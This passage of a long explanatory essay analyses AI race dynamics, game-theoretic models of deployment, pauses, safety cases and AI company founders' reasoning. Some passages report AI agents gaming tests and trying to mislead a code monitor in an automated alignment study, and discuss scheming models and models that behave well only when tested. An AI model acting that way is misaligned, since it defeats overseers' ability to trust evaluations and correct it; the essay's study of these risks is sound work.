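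One commenter thought the gain from winning might be as large as the loss from a catastrophe, since the winner could shape the entire future. The commenter added that for someone who would otherwise die of old age, a superintelligence built quickly might mean living almost forever. The author replied that few government leaders think this way, but that heads of AI companies very well might. A person with so much to gain would prefer restraint only if the probability of catastrophe were much higher.

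The essay also observes that the horror of losing to a rival doesn't affect the formula, which is true because a developer whose rival holds back cannot lose to it. But that horror does affect how much the developer must trust its rival before holding back. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, and the developer values winning at 1 and a catastrophe at −9. If it values losing to an aligned rival at −1, it should hold back when it is at least 44 per cent sure that the rival will. If it values losing at −5, it has to be at least 71 per cent sure.

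Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), researchers at the American research organisation RAND, find a similar condition for two countries in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline strategy and a faster one that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one country builds AGI, but the other also receives a payoff because it can adopt the technology later. If the first-mover advantage exceeds the perceived downside of going faster, including the risk of misalignment, both countries tend to accelerate. If the downside is greater, mutual restraint can become stable, though the countries may still accelerate. Under mutual restraint, both countries still pursue AGI, but more carefully.

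In a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) analyzes a series of games and eventually adds existential risks that accumulate over time. Root finds that these risks, too, could create conditions for cooperation.

### When the catastrophe cancels out

David Tan, a finance researcher, published a model in December 2025 that leads to the opposite conclusion. In the May 2026 revision, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan argues that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when rivals deploy AGI.

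Two players compete to deploy first. Deployment costs I, and the resulting AGI is aligned with probability π. An aligned AGI yields a prize V, of which the second player, the follower, gets a share S. A misaligned AGI costs each player D, whoever built it. The expected payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

Both contain the same term for catastrophe, −(1 − π)D. When a player subtracts one payoff from the other to see whether leading is better, that term disappears:

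leader − follower = (1 − 2S)πV − I.

Leading therefore beats following as soon as the prize exceeds

I ÷ [(1 − 2S)π].

D does not appear in this threshold. It does appear in the condition for deployment to be worth its risk, which is that the leader's own payoff is above zero. For that, the prize must exceed

[I + (1 − π)D] ÷ [(1 − S)π].

If I = 1, S = 0 (the winner gets everything) and the chance of alignment is 50 per cent, a rival deploys once the prize exceeds 2, although deployment is worth its risk only above 2 + D. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". If D is 10, it runs from 2 to 12. With a prize of 5, the leader expects to lose 3.5 and the follower 5. Each would rather lead than follow, even though both would get 0 if nobody deployed.

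The width of the region is the second threshold minus the first, which is D in this example, so the region widens as D grows. (Tan's proof subtracts in the opposite order, which would make the width negative, but the conclusion is correct.) A larger D doesn't make anyone deploy sooner, but it makes more of the prizes that trigger deployment too small to justify the risk.

Even a player who deployed only when its own expected benefit was positive would deploy too early, because it would ignore the other player's losses. Tan finds that when those losses are counted too, deployment makes sense only if the prize exceeds 2 + 2D, which is 22 in the example.

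Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that refrains from a first strike can expect peace to continue, so its payoff for waiting is about zero and the threshold for attacking rises with D. In his AGI race, waiting does not protect the follower from a catastrophe that the leader causes.

### The developer who thinks itself safer

So far both players have had the same chance of building an aligned AGI. Tan next considers a developer who believes its own chance is higher than its rival's. With S = 0, the developer compares

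leading: (own safety)V − (1 − own safety)D − I

following: −(1 − rival's safety)D.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

(own safety)V − I + D(own safety − rival's safety).

The catastrophe no longer cancels out, and the last term is an extra incentive to deploy first, which Tan calls the saviour premium. Suppose a developer thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of achieving alignment and its rival has a 40 per cent chance. If D is 5, the developer deploys once the prize exceeds 1 instead of 2. If D is 10, it deploys for any prize. The worse such a developer thinks a catastrophe would be, the more it hurries. Several leading companies have justified their part in the race with reasoning of this kind.

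The same term has the opposite effect for a developer who believes its rival is safer. If its own chance is 40 per cent and the rival's is 50, a D of 10 raises the threshold from 2.5 to 5. So the effect of a warning depends on how safe a developer thinks it is compared with its rival, and two rivals who each claim to be safer can't both be right.

Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster, would help only if it led governments to change the payoffs, for example by making developers liable. Many people expect such a disaster to make the world take the danger seriously, and it might convince developers that D is larger than they had thought. In his basic model that changes nothing, and among developers who each think themselves safer than the others, it speeds up the race.

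Grace had made a similar point about overconfidence in a 2023 article for TIME. She compared humanity to a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore that everyone could reach by stepping carefully. One person sees that sprinting might drown them all, but also that Bob might sprint anyway, and thinks "I bet I can sprint more carefully than Bob".

### Would the rival deploy anyway?

Tan's players ignore a catastrophe that makes restraint stable in the other models because Tan, in setting the follower's payoff, assumes that if one player waits, the other deploys just as soon and just as unsafely. The LessWrong essay's payoffs give the same result when the rival is certain to build, because catastrophe is then equally likely whatever the developer does and so doesn't affect the choice. The danger of catastrophe restrains a developer only when the rival might hold back.

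Tan's example extends easily to a rival who might. Let r be the probability that the rival deploys if the developer waits, and suppose that otherwise nobody deploys. The developer's expected payoff from waiting is then −r(1 − π)D, and the prize that makes it deploy rises from 2 to

2 + (1 − r)D.

| Chance that the rival deploys anyway | Threshold if D = 10 | Threshold if D = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 2 |
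| 90% | 3 | 4 |
| 50% | 7 | 12 |
| 0% | 12 | 22 |

Doubling D does not change the threshold for a developer that is certain its rival will go ahead. It raises the threshold by 1 if the developer thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the rival will wait, and by 5 if it thinks the chance is even. Warnings about the danger therefore work best on developers that believe their rivals may wait.

Tan defends his assumption by distinguishing two stages. He writes that Abraham and colleagues describe the situation before a race begins, when each side can still decide whether to cooperate, while he describes a race already under way, in which the opponent accelerates by default. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do if the rival will race no matter what, because they consider that scenario unrealistic. They argue that a country makes its rival less likely to race by holding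 back. Racing can convince the rival that it must race too, whereas a country that holds back can still use diplomacy or threats to stop the other.

They also denied in 2025 that a true race to AGI existed. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, talent still moved between countries and laboratories, and developers released many leading models for anyone to download. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, concluded that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, although many Americans already described the two countries as being in a race. This evidence concerns governments, whereas companies compete openly, and Abraham and colleagues start from the premise that companies are racing to develop AGI. Tan's assumption may therefore fit two companies close to deployment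 better than it fits the American and Chinese governments.

A developer has some reason to wait even when a rival is certain to deploy, provided the rival is not about to do so. Tan assumes that the chance of alignment grows with the time spent on safety research. If the rival would take long enough to raise its chance from 50 to 60 per cent, waiting reduces the expected catastrophe, and the developer's threshold becomes 2 + 0.2D. With D = 10, the threshold is 4 instead of 2.

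### When the winner is the AI

Grace wrote in TIME that one side in an ordinary arms race can at least get ahead and win, but in an AI race "the winner may be advanced AI itself", so rushing is the losing move. Her argument is that the developer who finishes first probably won't get the prize, which is different from arguing that a catastrophe would be very bad.

In Tan's basic model, that argument has some force even when a rival is certain to deploy, because his first threshold depends on π, the chance of alignment, but not on D. With I = 1 and S = 0, the threshold is 1 ÷ π, which is 2 if the chance of alignment is 50 per cent, 10 if it is 10 per cent and 100 if it is 1 per cent. If the chance is zero, the developer cannot win the prize and would only waste the cost of deployment, which fits Grace's earlier point about near-certain death. But the deterrent is weak at any probability much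 above zero, since developers may believe that AGI is worth thousands of times what it costs to deploy.

Grace also asked how much the danger grows when more parties speed up. In Tan's model, a second developer adds no risk because the first deployment ends the game. But suppose two AGIs each have an independent 50 per cent chance of being unsafe, and either one could cause a catastrophe. The total risk is then 50 per cent if one developer deploys and 75 per cent if both do, so a developer would lower the risk by holding back even if its rival went ahead. The LessWrong essay's author accepts that if a loser's misaligned AI could also destroy the world, restraint could be the better choice whatever the rival did, as long as the probability of catastrophe was high enough. How far this applies depends on whether the first AGI could prevent or defeat later ones.

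### What else a persuader has to change

To stop racing, a developer has to believe both that the danger is real and that its rivals will hold back. Privately convincing one company of the danger may leave it just as sure that its competitors will deploy. Abraham and colleagues expect countries to keep accelerating until they design ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks. Common knowledge means that each side knows the danger, knows that the other side knows it, and so on. Public statements and joint meetings create it better than separate conversations do. Tan doubts that voluntary pause agreements can work, because they don't change the payoffs. In a stag hunt, however, they can work without changing the payoffs, as long as both sides believe that the other will comply.

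That belief is easier to hold when each side can check on the other, but checking can also be dangerous. In Tan's model, a leader is reassured and can be careful if reliable monitoring shows that its rival is still years away. Near the finish, though, a developer that sees it is about to lose may rush out an unsafe system. A persuader would do better to arrange monitoring early, along with an agreement about what happens at the end of the race.

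For knowledge of the danger to stop a race, developers also have to doubt that they are safer than their rivals. Outside tests that compare companies' precautions could provide evidence of who is safer, though a company that came out ahead might use the result to justify hurrying.

Guaranteeing the follower a share of the prize also weakens the incentive to race. In Tan's example, a quarter share raises the deployment threshold from 2 to 4. With D = 10, a share of about 45 per cent raises it to 22, the level at which deployment benefits the two players together. At equal shares, neither has any reason to be first. A windfall clause, an agreement to redistribute the profits of AGI, is one way to share the prize, but it would not reassure a government that fears conquest more than poverty.

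Some ways to discourage racing don't depend on anyone's beliefs about the danger. If the leader alone had to pay a penalty for a misaligned AGI, the penalty would not cancel out. Tan calculates that it would have to equal 2D, twice the cost of global ruin, to make the leader wait as long as it should. He suggests that developers post the money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. He acknowledges that nobody could post that much, but a smaller sum would still raise the threshold. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a harsher measure, in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's most advanced projects. This would make racing alone less attractive, but it could also escalate into war, and they are unsure whether anyone should try it.

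Finally, a persuader has to be careful not to make the prize look larger. A warning that AGI will be powerful enough to destroy the world also implies that it will be powerful enough to rule it. Suppose a developer in Tan's example thinks AGI is worth 1 and would do 1 unit of damage if misaligned. The developer waits because the prize of 1 is below 2. If a persuader convinces it that both figures are ten times as high, the damage cancels out but the prize is now 10, so the developer deploys. Rendall and colleagues see a similar difficulty with governments. Policymakers who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction may neglect the danger of losing control of it, but they also have less reason to start a war to stop a rival from building it.

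## Whether safety can be solved before AGI exists

People who ask developers to wait assume that someone will use the time to find out how to make AGI safe. The example with ten projects left out this possibility, so extra time alone did not make anyone's AGI safer. In reality it might, depending on how fast safety research moves compared with capabilities research and whether a delay slows both.

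### The safety range and the capability frontier

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, has a simple model in which a developer must keep its capability frontier inside its safety range. The frontier is the most powerful AI system the developer has built or released so far, and the safety range extends up to the most powerful system it could build or release safely. Safety research expands the range, and risk evaluation helps the developer see how close the frontier is to the edge. Carlsmith calls the ability to stop before crossing that edge "capability restraint".

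He compares this to exploring a dark cave where some of the rock is covered in toxic slime that gives off poison gas when touched. Safety research is the explorers' heat lamp, which melts the slime safely, and risk evaluation is their weak torch for finding it. They also need capability restraint, which is the ability to stand still until they have melted the slime ahead.

To see when a delay helps, suppose that on some scale of ability the frontier is at level 8, the safety range ends at level 10, and AGI is at level 14.

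| Frontier rises each year by | Safety range rises each year by | Frontier leaves the range | Is AGI within the range when it arrives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 levels | 1 level | after 2 years, at level 12 | No |
| 1 level | 0.5 levels | after 4 years, at level 12 | No |
| 1 level | 0.75 levels | after 8 years, at level 16 | Yes |

If a slowdown halves the speed of both capabilities and safety research, it delays by two years the point at which the developer can no longer build its systems safely, but that point comes at the same level of capability. If the slowdown halves the speed of capabilities research but cuts the speed of safety research by only a quarter, the developer can still build AGI safely when it gets there.

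Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a slowdown would give safety researchers more time to learn from each generation of AI systems. If racing doubled the speed of AI development, each generation would replace the last in half the time, so researchers would have half as long to learn from it. They would make less progress at every level of capability, and less in total by the time AGI arrived. Competition also pushes developers to put their staff and AI systems to work on capabilities and on fending off rivals, which leaves even less for safety.

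Carlsmith admits his picture is crude. Ability has many dimensions, safety comes in degrees, and a developer that could build a system safely may still build it carelessly. Developers also differ in how capable a system they can build safely, so one company's caution does not protect anyone from another whose most capable systems are already beyond what it can make safe.

### How much a year of research adds

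Tan's model of the race includes a formula for the value of research time. After t years of safety research, the chance that an AGI is aligned is

1 − exp(−λt),

where λ is the learning rate. Without any research the chance is zero, and with more research it approaches certainty but never reaches it. If λ is 0.1 a year, the chance is 18 per cent after two years and 26 per cent after three, so the third year adds about 8 percentage points. Each year removes the same share of the remaining risk, a little under a tenth, so later years add less. The eleventh year adds only 3.5 points.

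Tan gives no value for λ and assumes only that it is above zero. The value of an extra year depends heavily on it:

| λ (per year) | Chance of alignment after 2 years | After 3 years | Gain from the third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2% | 3% | 1 point |
| 0.1 | 18% | 26% | 8 points |
| 0.4 | 55% | 70% | 15 points |
| 2 | 98% | almost 100% | 2 points |

The third year helps most if the problem is moderately hard, because one more year makes little difference to a very hard problem, and researchers will already have nearly solved an easy one. In the example with ten projects, withdrawing all three careful projects was worthwhile only if the extra time added about 14 points a year. On Tan's curve, the third year adds that much only if λ is between roughly 0.3 and 0.55.

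Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that there can be no decisive evidence about how hard alignment is until sufficiently capable systems exist. They add that many commentators think safety research is progressing substantially more slowly than capabilities, and researchers expect most current alignment techniques to work only up to a certain level of ability.

There are also reasons for optimism. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the researcher Garriga-Alonso says that models learn to understand human values fairly well just from training on human writing. That leaves developers less to teach them by trial and error. But a system can understand what people value without caring about it, and that understanding would help a system that aimed to deceive people.

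### Do researchers need the frontier systems first?

Slowing capabilities research may also slow alignment research, if researchers learn mainly by studying increasingly capable systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, list this among the arguments in its favour. Researchers ultimately have to align systems at least as capable as people, and it is often hard to tell whether a result from a weaker system will still hold for a stronger one.

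In Tan's formula, λ would then rise when capabilities research speeds up. Suppose that AGI is six years away at the normal pace and three years away if developers race, and that λ is 0.1 at the normal pace. If learning depends only on time, racing lowers the chance of alignment from 45 to 26 per cent. If it depends only on how far capabilities have advanced, racing doubles λ but halves the time, so the chance stays at 45 per cent. If it depends equally on both, racing lowers the chance to 36 per cent.

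Racing would set safety research back unless researchers could learn as much from a system in six months as they otherwise would in a year. They might if they could quickly answer all their questions about each system and then had to wait for the next one. Otherwise, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's point about halved study time still applies, even if safety research requires frontier systems.

Opponents of racing also reply that better models cannot by themselves prevent misuse, war between rivals or a gradual handover of power to AI systems. Those dangers call for legislation and public debate, which take time, and a race makes both harder because developers keep their work secret.

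As Grace allowed, the need for advanced systems may be a reason to save a pause for later. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, prefers rules that apply at each new level of development to a single pause in which researchers solve the problem once and for all. A developer could move to the next level once it met the safety standard for that level. Researchers would keep working on real AI systems in the meantime, so the rules would have to leave them enough computing power and access to capable models.

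Carlsmith reports that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, who advocate a pause, do not think people are currently intelligent enough to solve alignment. They would rather use the pause to enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to the enhanced researchers. This plan doesn't require frontier models, but Carlsmith expects biological methods to take more than a decade. Someone would have to develop the enhancements and create the enhanced people, who would then have to do the research at the speed of a biological brain.

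### AI systems as alignment researchers

Frontier systems may be useful as researchers as well as objects of study. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith describes one feedback loop in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, and another in which they help make AI safer. He wants developers to use the safety loop to outpace or restrain the capabilities loop. Someone who expects AI systems to do most of the alignment research might therefore see little point in stopping development before they can do it.

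There is already some evidence that AI agents can do part of alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and the agents outperformed human researchers. The paper argues that a shortage of human researchers now limits progress in alignment, because there are far more promising ideas than people to test them.

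In August 2026 Anthropic published a broader study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. It covered ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery, seeking power and helping with harmful requests. For each one, five agents running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to train the behaviour out of a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). An agent would read the literature, propose a method and write a short paper about it. After a separate AI monitor checked the code, the agent had about 30 minutes on one powerful chip to train the model. The agents shared their results on a forum and a leaderboard.

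Chen and colleagues measured each behaviour with three to five public tests. They scored a method by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents could not train on test questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

The top method beat the untrained model on all ten behaviours in a further test that the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. On almost every behaviour, they also did better in conversations of one to five turns in which another AI tried to provoke the model.

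For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical safety research spent up to eight hours each developing ideas. They submitted 30, covering seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than those that chose their own direction. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, whereas the researchers received $150.

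Chen and colleagues do not consider this a direct comparison, because the human researchers never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflated it. The human researchers also may not have been the strongest in the field.

The improvements were often partial. In two comparisons on flattery, the complete set-up closed 23 and 29 per cent of the gap. The check on general abilities could miss fairly large losses. Scores for following detailed instructions fell for all ten behaviours, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, but the test had too few questions to rule out chance.

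Chen and colleagues also tried the agents on a model closer to those that companies release. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. It could create training examples but not invent new training methods. The best result scored 65 per cent on the behavioural audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. This experiment is a better guide to whether one generation of AI could help align the next, though the difference in ability was small.

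All of this concerns failures that people already know how to measure. Agents need a score to improve, so they might miss a dangerous behaviour that first appears in a more capable system and that nobody has yet learned to measure. Harder failures may show up only after a system has worked on its own for days, which makes each experiment slow. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment might therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. They also did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

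Chen and colleagues also confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases. Usually an agent trained the same model again, hoping for a luckier score, but some copied the format of the tests or tried to mislead the monitor. None of the methods they reported came from cheating, but they add that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. *Can we safely automate alignment research*, another of Carlsmith's essays, considers a more worrying possibility, that the automated researcher is a schemer, which pretends to be aligned while pursuing its own goals. People would then have to judge alignment research produced by a system whose goals might conflict with that research succeeding.

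Carlsmith argues that even if AI systems do nearly all the alignment work, "it still matters how much time they have". Automation that doubles the speed of both safety and capabilities research leaves the result of Tan's formula unchanged, because λ doubles and the time until AGI halves. If λ triples while the time still halves, the chance of alignment rises from 45 to 59 per cent in the example where AGI was originally six years away. The prospect of automated research is therefore a reason to time a pause for when capable systems are available, and to make sure they are used for safety research during it.

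### Hardware that piles up during a pause

A pause might also make progress more abrupt afterwards. If developers stop training larger models while factories keep making chips and researchers keep improving algorithms, developers can make a much bigger jump when the pause ends, and may skip several levels of capability that safety researchers would otherwise have had time to study. Rohin Shah raised this objection in a comment on Grace's essay, as did Nora Belrose in 2023.

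Carlsmith quotes a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If that continued during a two-year pause, the same chips would be eight times as effective at the end. If developers also acquired four times as many chips during the pause, they could suddenly train models with 32 times the effective computing power when it ended.

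That is probably too high, because researchers need computing power for experiments and would find improvements more slowly without it. A pause can also cover hardware. Production of the most advanced chips depends on a few companies, such as the Dutch machine maker ASML and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, so governments could limit production or monitor large data centres. They could tighten the limits on computing power as algorithms improved. They could also end the pause in stages, with a safety review before each increase, so that developers did not use all the accumulated hardware at once.

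The objection applies mainly to a worldwide pause that lets chip production continue. If only one company stops training, little hardware sits idle, because its rivals can use the chips it does not buy. The danger in that case is that those rivals take its place.

Better algorithms also limit how long a pause can last. At the rate of algorithmic progress Ho and colleagues estimated, a secret project with a tenth of the leaders' computing power would catch up with the paused leaders in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would need about four and a half. Carlsmith thinks that a large coalition of countries could prevent this for at least a few years, but he doubts that a pause could last for decades. Research on algorithms is much harder to detect than a data centre, and searching for it thoroughly would require frightening levels of surveillance.

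### What delay costs

About 60 million people die each year, and a safe superintelligence might save many of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered this drawback of delay in a 2026 paper that Carlsmith discusses. Bostrom counted only the interests of people alive today and assumed that a safe superintelligence would make their lives much longer and better. He concluded that they would generally benefit from a slowdown of a few years at most. In his analysis, this can be true even if the initial risk of dying from superintelligence is 99 per cent, because the benefit of waiting depends on how fast the risk falls.

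Carlsmith accepts the trade-off but thinks Bostrom overstates the harm of waiting. Bostrom gives the average person a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, but 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, which is 0.75 per cent. At that rate, waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by somewhat less than one percentage point. Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily achieve that, at least for a few years. In Tan's formula with λ at 0.1, the third year lowers the risk by almost eight points.

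The best length of delay depends on how fast researchers learn (λ). Suppose someone only wants to be alive when an aligned AGI arrives. With Bostrom's death rate and a λ of 0.1, their chance is highest, at 53 per cent, if AGI arrives after about 16 years of safety research. If λ is 1, the best time is after about four years. With Carlsmith's death rate, the best times are after about 27 and five years, respectively. This simple calculation leaves out ageing and quality of life, but it suggests that a short delay is best for people alive today only if safety research is fast.

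The case for waiting is stronger if future generations count. Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that every delay in settling the universe prevents an enormous number of possible lives. But he concluded that utilitarians should care far more about preventing extinction, because lowering its probability by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

But humanity faces other dangers while it waits. Carlsmith puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, at about 0.1 per cent a year. If a safe superintelligence would eliminate that risk, a delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points for each year it lasts. The threshold would rise if weaker AI systems made it easier to create biological weapons, and fall if such systems helped to defend against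 them. Carlsmith guesses that a well-coordinated world would delay superintelligence for several years, but he criticises advocates of delay who ignore its downsides.

Tan says that the losses from deploying late are "recoverable and finite", whereas deploying too early could lead to global ruin. That is fair for lost economic growth, but people who die during the delay cannot be brought back. The better argument for waiting is that a catastrophe would kill those people too, along with everyone else.

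### What "solved" would mean

A developer that promises to wait for a solution to alignment needs to know what would count as one. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith says that solving the problem means safely getting the main benefits of superintelligent agents. He distinguishes this from avoiding the problem by never building such agents, and from handling it by building them without trying to use their full abilities. In notes with almost the same title, *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, he adds that a solution does not have to work for the most powerful AI that physics allows.

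A developer also has to decide how confident it must be that AGI will be safe before going ahead. On Tan's curve with λ at 0.1, the chance of alignment reaches 90 per cent after 23 years of research, 99 per cent after 46 and 99.9 per cent after 69, but never 100 per cent. Carlsmith therefore warns against demanding a formal proof or near-total agreement among experts before development resumes. He would keep weighing the safety gained from another year of delay against the downsides of waiting.

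Someone then has to check whether a developer has met the standard. One method is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular step. A developer can prepare one before training a more capable model as well as before releasing it. The earlier case matters if the model could be dangerous inside the company before release. Carlsmith thinks the law should forbid a company to proceed until a neutral third party has approved its case, and that the case should be at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial aircraft. He says this is "vastly more than AI companies currently need to do".

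Within one country, the third party could be a government regulator that builds no AI and keeps companies' secrets. A suitable third party is much harder to find between rival countries. To judge an American company's safety case, an international body might need to see the company's most valuable methods, and the United States would fear that Chinese staff would pass them on. The countries could share everything, but the leading country would give up its advantage. If they shared nothing, they might be able to agree on when to stop but not on when it was safe to continue.

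Even a neutral and competent reviewer depends on the quality of the tests. If a model can tell a test from ordinary use, it may behave well only during the test, so a good result is weak evidence of how it will behave after release, and a bad result is more informative. Developers can look for signs that a model recognises tests, and Chen and colleagues rejected training methods that made their larger models more likely to recognise them. But a training method that teaches a model to hide this awareness could pass the same check.

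Researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog want to be confident that when an alignment process appears to succeed, it has. They think they and others are unlikely to manage this adequately in time, and even less likely to know if they have. They write that a definitive solution could take many years, while regulation is sparse, companies are competing, and deploying powerful AI promises enormous benefits.

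## The reply that a more careful developer should get there first

A developer can accept that nobody knows how to make AGI safe and still decide to build it. If AGI is coming anyway, it matters who builds it, and someone who fears the danger will probably take more care than someone who dismisses it. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic reasoned this way, as the Singularity Institute had when it hoped to build a safe AGI itself. Developers who reason this way are hard to persuade to wait because they already accept most of the case for waiting.

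### The case for building

The reply depends on the claim that no developer can prevent AGI by staying out. When competitors are only months behind, a company that withdraws delays AGI only slightly, and a careful one leaves the race to careless developers. By the same reasoning, a careful company that joins the race improves the odds that the first AGI is safe.

A careful developer can also do research that outsiders cannot. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic says it wants to study the largest models partly because some safety methods, such as debate, work only on them. In debate, AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge their answers. If future models are very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only work on large models will produce convincing evidence of the danger. The company also thinks research isn't enough, because somebody has to know how to build the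 results into real systems quickly.

A leading developer can also influence the law. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), writes that Anthropic helped to pass transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. He now wants outside experts to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that failed. Lawmakers may take such a proposal more seriously from a company it would bind than from a charity.

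But a company worried about safety does not always back stricter laws. Amodei had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill aimed at catastrophic risks, because he thought rules written so early might miss the real dangers.

### What the founders had accepted

DeepMind, which started in London in 2010, had early ties to the Singularity Institute. Two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, met the investor Peter Thiel through the Institute's circle. Thiel, who also gave money to the Institute, became an early backer of DeepMind, as did Jaan Tallinn. Legg already believed that AI was dangerous, and in a 2011 interview he called it his number one risk for the century. He concluded that DeepMind should work on safety while it tried to build AGI, rather than wait.

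The reasoning behind OpenAI is easier to follow because Musk's lawsuit against Altman made the founders' emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before.

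Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would try to recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers, with a nonprofit holding the technology on the world's behalf. A month later he added that safety should be "a first-class requirement". He wanted to pay researchers partly in shares of Y Combinator's start-ups, so that their wealth would not depend on what they built. He also promised to support regulation but suggested delaying a public letter about it until the laboratory was under way.

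Musk agreed to all of this. In his emails, though, he worried more about DeepMind controlling an AI than about nobody controlling it. He wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". His remedy was to spread the technology widely.

In January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court papers warned Musk that this remedy, publishing everything, would not solve the safety problem and might make it worse. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, largely conceded the point. He wrote that if a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one, openness could help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware. Musk replied "Yup" to Sutskever's conclusion that OpenAI would become less open as it got closer to AGI, and that openness helped with recruitment in the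 meantime.

Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI and started the company in 2021, accepted more of the safety argument than either group before them. Anthropic states that nobody knows how to train very powerful AI systems to behave well, and that competition could lead companies or countries to deploy systems they cannot trust. It says it might prefer the transition to take centuries, but that it must prepare for what it expects, not what it hopes for. It also accepts that safety might be impossible, in which case it would try to prove this and raise the alarm. In a slightly less bad case, the right course might be to halt AI progress while researchers worked on the problem.

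Anthropic disagreed with the advocates of waiting mainly about what one company could achieve by waiting. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told the US Senate that the need for safety research on the most advanced systems was a major reason the company existed. Kouteiheika, a commenter on Hacker News, quotes a passage in which the company calls its position "a calculated bet" that safety-focused developers should be at the frontier if powerful AI is coming regardless. The commenter was unimpressed and thought the greater danger was that the rich and powerful would keep the technology for themselves.

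In 2023 Musk founded xAI to compete with OpenAI, which he had helped found to compete with Google. Hagy (2023) reported in Fortune that Musk and Altman agreed that AI could wipe out humanity, and were racing each other to build a superintelligence for that reason. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had heard of the plan some months earlier, believed that Musk meant well but begged him not to go ahead.

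### What one more careful developer adds

Each founder had a reason to think the existing companies were the wrong ones to build AGI first, but each new company also added a competitor. The example with ten projects, three careful (50 per cent safe) and seven careless (10 per cent safe), can show both effects.

| Who joins the ten projects | Average wait for the first AGI | Chance that it is safe |
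|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 24.0 months | 22.0% |
| One careful project | 21.8 months | 24.5% |
| One careful project, which provokes a careless one | 20.0 months | 23.3% |
| One project that only believes it is careful | 21.8 months | 20.9% |

A careful newcomer raises the chance of a safe outcome by 2.5 percentage points but shortens the time for safety research by 2.2 months. That is a good trade unless a year of research would have added more than about 14 points. If the newcomer provokes a careless rival, the gain shrinks to 1.3 points and the lost time grows to four months, so the trade is bad if a year of research adds more than four points. In Tan's formula with a learning rate of 0.1, the third year adds eight. The newcomer could still make up the difference if the others adopted its safety research and this raised everyone's chances by a little over one point.

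The founders' case therefore depends on how rivals respond and on whether the newcomer stays careful. In *Anthropic*, his reading notes on the company's *Core Views*, Matuschak found that the document addressed neither point. He wrote that founders, investors, employees and the company itself would all have strong incentives to speed up, and that a claim that they would resist needed a much longer defence. He also asked why other laboratories would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work.

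Anthropic did hold back at first. It trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to release Claude only when the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed, and it generally does not publish its capabilities research. A developer that wanted to study the frontier without pushing it forward would do the same, but this is harder once the company leads. Anthropic predicted in a leaked pitch deck that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up, which seems like a reason to try to get ahead.

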